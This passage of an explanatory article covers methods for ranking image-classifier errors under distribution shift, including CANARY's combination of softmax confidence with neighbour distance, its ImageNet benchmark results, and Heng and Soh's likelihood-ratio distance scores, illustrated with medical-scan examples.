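The certificate assumes that future scans come from the same population as the calibration scans. Suppose a rule has an error rate of 2% among the scans it accepts at the home clinic. Later, one in five accepted scans comes from a new machine, and the model gets 30% of those wrong. The error rate among accepted scans is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The calculation behind the certificate was correct, but it used no scans from the new machine.

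A fresh batch of labelled scans would allow a new certificate, though perhaps only at low coverage.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds distance more selectively. Its method, CANARY, is designed to use only the feature information that confidence does not already reflect.

One of their networks describes each image by 768 features, which softmax confidence reduces to a single number. At any image, this number changes fastest along one direction in feature space. A small step along any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged. With two features, for example, confidence might depend only on the first. Images at (3, 0) and (3, 5) would have equal confidence, even if the second feature was close to 0 in every training image.

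Any single score, even a perfect error score, is locally insensitive to some directions. This matters only if those directions contain information about errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that geometry alone cannot determine whether they do, and they tested many ways of measuring distance.

Used alone, distances measured within the predicted class had an error AUROC 5.6 points higher than distances from the whole training set. Combining each distance with softmax confidence shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points, because distance within a class largely reflects how clearly an image belongs to that class, which confidence already measures. The smaller advantage still mattered on difficult natural photographs, where distance within the class helped every network, while distance from the whole training set made the combined score worse for one.

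### How CANARY combines the signals

CANARY requires no further training of the classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. For a new image, remove these directions and keep what is left, the *residual*.
2. Measure the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correct training images of the predicted class.
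3. Turn the distance into a percentile. The typicality t is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. In the same way, turn the softmax confidence into a percentile m, which is higher for more confident predictions.
4. Compute the final score, w ln m + (1 − w) ln t, with a weight w chosen to give the best error AUROC on clean validation images.

Suppose image A has a confidence percentile of 0.5 and a typicality of 0.6. Image B has a confidence percentile of 0.9 but a typicality of only 0.01, so it is very unusual for its predicted class. Confidence alone ranks B above A. With w = 0.95, B scores −0.33 and A scores −0.68, so B stays ahead. With w = 0.8, B scores −1.01 and A scores −0.66, so A moves ahead.

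The percentiles probably explain why CANARY avoids the damage in Gogulapati's experiment. They spread the crowded confident predictions evenly over the scale, so small differences in confidence still count. CANARY also chooses how much weight to give distance by how well the resulting score ranks errors, so it can give distance very little weight if it doesn't help.

Measuring distance to neighbours avoids assuming a particular shape for each class. The residuals were close to a normal distribution in some networks, but in others they had many more extreme values. Methods that assume a normal distribution did well on one kind of network and worse on the other, while neighbour distance was best or nearly best on all the networks.

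The residual seems less important than Shin and Kim's account suggests. They varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, and the error AUROC of the final score changed by at most 0.0021. They argue that confidence already contains the information in these directions, so keeping them does no harm. If so, removing them mainly saves storage and computation.

### 385 tests and mostly small gains

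Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 tests. Of the 77 versions, 75 are artificial corruptions. The other two are ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. They also tested on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of objects taken under varied conditions.

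The table gives error AUROC for softmax confidence and then for CANARY.

| Network | Weight on confidence | All 77 shifts | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.854 → 0.855 | 0.684 → 0.687 | 0.827 → 0.829 | 0.822 → 0.822 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.839 → 0.840 | 0.554 → 0.556 | 0.824 → 0.831 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.853 → 0.858 | 0.698 → 0.712 | 0.837 → 0.852 | 0.818 → 0.826 |
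| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.830 → 0.838 | 0.669 → 0.680 | 0.820 → 0.839 | 0.794 → 0.809 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.832 → 0.841 | 0.624 → 0.640 | 0.813 → 0.841 | 0.802 → 0.820 |

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 tests by excess AURC, and in 379 by error AUROC. Its largest loss in error AUROC was 0.0002. It was the best of 20 methods by excess AURC in 308 tests.

This consistency means a developer can add the method with little risk of making the ranking worse, but the gains can be small. For ViT-B/16, error AUROC rose by an average of 0.0008, which means that out of 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, about eight more are in the correct order. A weight of 0.95 keeps the new score close to the old one, which limits both the harm and the benefit. The tests also overlap heavily, since 375 of them use artificial corruptions and only ten use the natural collections.

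Gains on the natural shifts were larger, up to 0.028 for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, or about 280 pairs in 10,000. But the ranking often remained poor. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence was little better than chance with or without CANARY.

fDBD, a rival score based on distance to the boundary between classes, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R with all five networks. Measured by excess AURC, however, it matched or improved on softmax confidence in only 53 of the 385 tests. A developer might prefer fDBD if they know what kind of shift to expect, but otherwise they have good reason to choose CANARY.

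Shin and Kim found that CANARY helped most when softmax confidence ranked errors poorly on clean images. This also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The average gain was 0.0008 for the version whose confidence ranked errors better and 0.0042 for the other. They conclude that the quality of the original confidence drives the gain, but the final training could also have changed the features in other ways.

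CANARY can lower the score of a confident error that looks unusual for its predicted class, such as some of the outliers in the skin-lesion study. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, it cannot catch an error that looks typical of the wrong class. For example, a small, round cancer deep inside the benign cluster would keep its high score. The method also lowers the scores of cases that are distant but easy, though a weight close to 1 limits how many of these a clinic would refer needlessly.

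### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Ordinary distance scores describe where the training examples lie and ignore whether the model got them right. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use both the right and the wrong answers. Let p(right) be the density of correctly classified inputs around x, and p(wrong) the density of misclassified ones. Their ideal score is the *likelihood ratio*

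s(x) = p(right) ÷ p(wrong)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

The ideal order is the same as in Chow's rule, because the odds that an answer is right are the likelihood ratio times a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. The new framework therefore offers other ways to estimate that order. The maximum softmax probability would already be optimal if it always equaled the true chance of being right.

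Heng and Soh also examine the gap between the two largest logits, a score that Liang and colleagues proposed. This score ranks inputs optimally if confidence is accurate and the remaining classes have almost no probability. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking.

They propose two new distance scores. Δ-MDS fits bell-shaped distributions to the features of right and wrong training answers and compares the Mahalanobis distances to each. Δ-KNN uses nearest neighbours. If u is the distance to the k-th nearest right answer and v the distance to the k-th nearest wrong one, then

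score = ln v − ln u

In practice they average the log-distances over the k nearest neighbours, which worked better.

Δ-KNN compares a case's distance from the wrong answers with its distance from the right ones, so a distant but easy case can score as well as a nearby one. Suppose one scan lies 2 units from the right answers and 6 from the wrong ones, and a foreign scan lies 20 and 60 units away. An ordinary distance rule would rate the foreign scan as much less reliable, but Δ-KNN gives both scans a score of ln 3, or about 1.1, because each is three times as far from the wrong answers as from the right ones.

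Heng and Soh tested their scores on conventional classifiers and on *vision-language models* such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each possible label. Users can add labels to such models as needed, so Heng and Soh expect most practical shifts to be covariate shifts. They report that their methods outperformed existing scores under these shifts, including on CLIP, and that adding a distance score to a logit-based one worked well. The logit gap generally beat the maximum softmax probability. Unlike the logit gap, the new distance scores need a set of labelled images to establish which answers are wrong, so using them gives up part of the convenience of a model that can classify without task-specific training.

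The theory does not guarantee these gains, because it assumes that Δ-MDS uses the right distributions and that Δ-KNN has a very large number of both right and wrong answers. But many networks, like one that Guérin and colleagues tested, make only a few errors per class on their training data. The theory also includes right and wrong answers from every data source the model will be used on, while the errors in the training data come only from the source the model was trained on.

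Combining scores has a similar limit. Two optimal scores would rank the same inputs identically, so adding them together would not change the ranking. Any improvement must come from one score correcting errors in the other's ranking.

Unlike CANARY, this approach can in principle detect an error inside the wrong cluster. Suppose a cancer lies 1 unit from correctly classified benign lesions. If the training data contain a similar cancer 0.5 units away that the network missed, Δ-KNN with k = 1 gives a score of ln 0.5, or −0.7, and the clinic can refer the case. If the nearest recorded error is 6 units away, the score is ln 6, or 1.8, and the wrong answer ranks among the model's safest.
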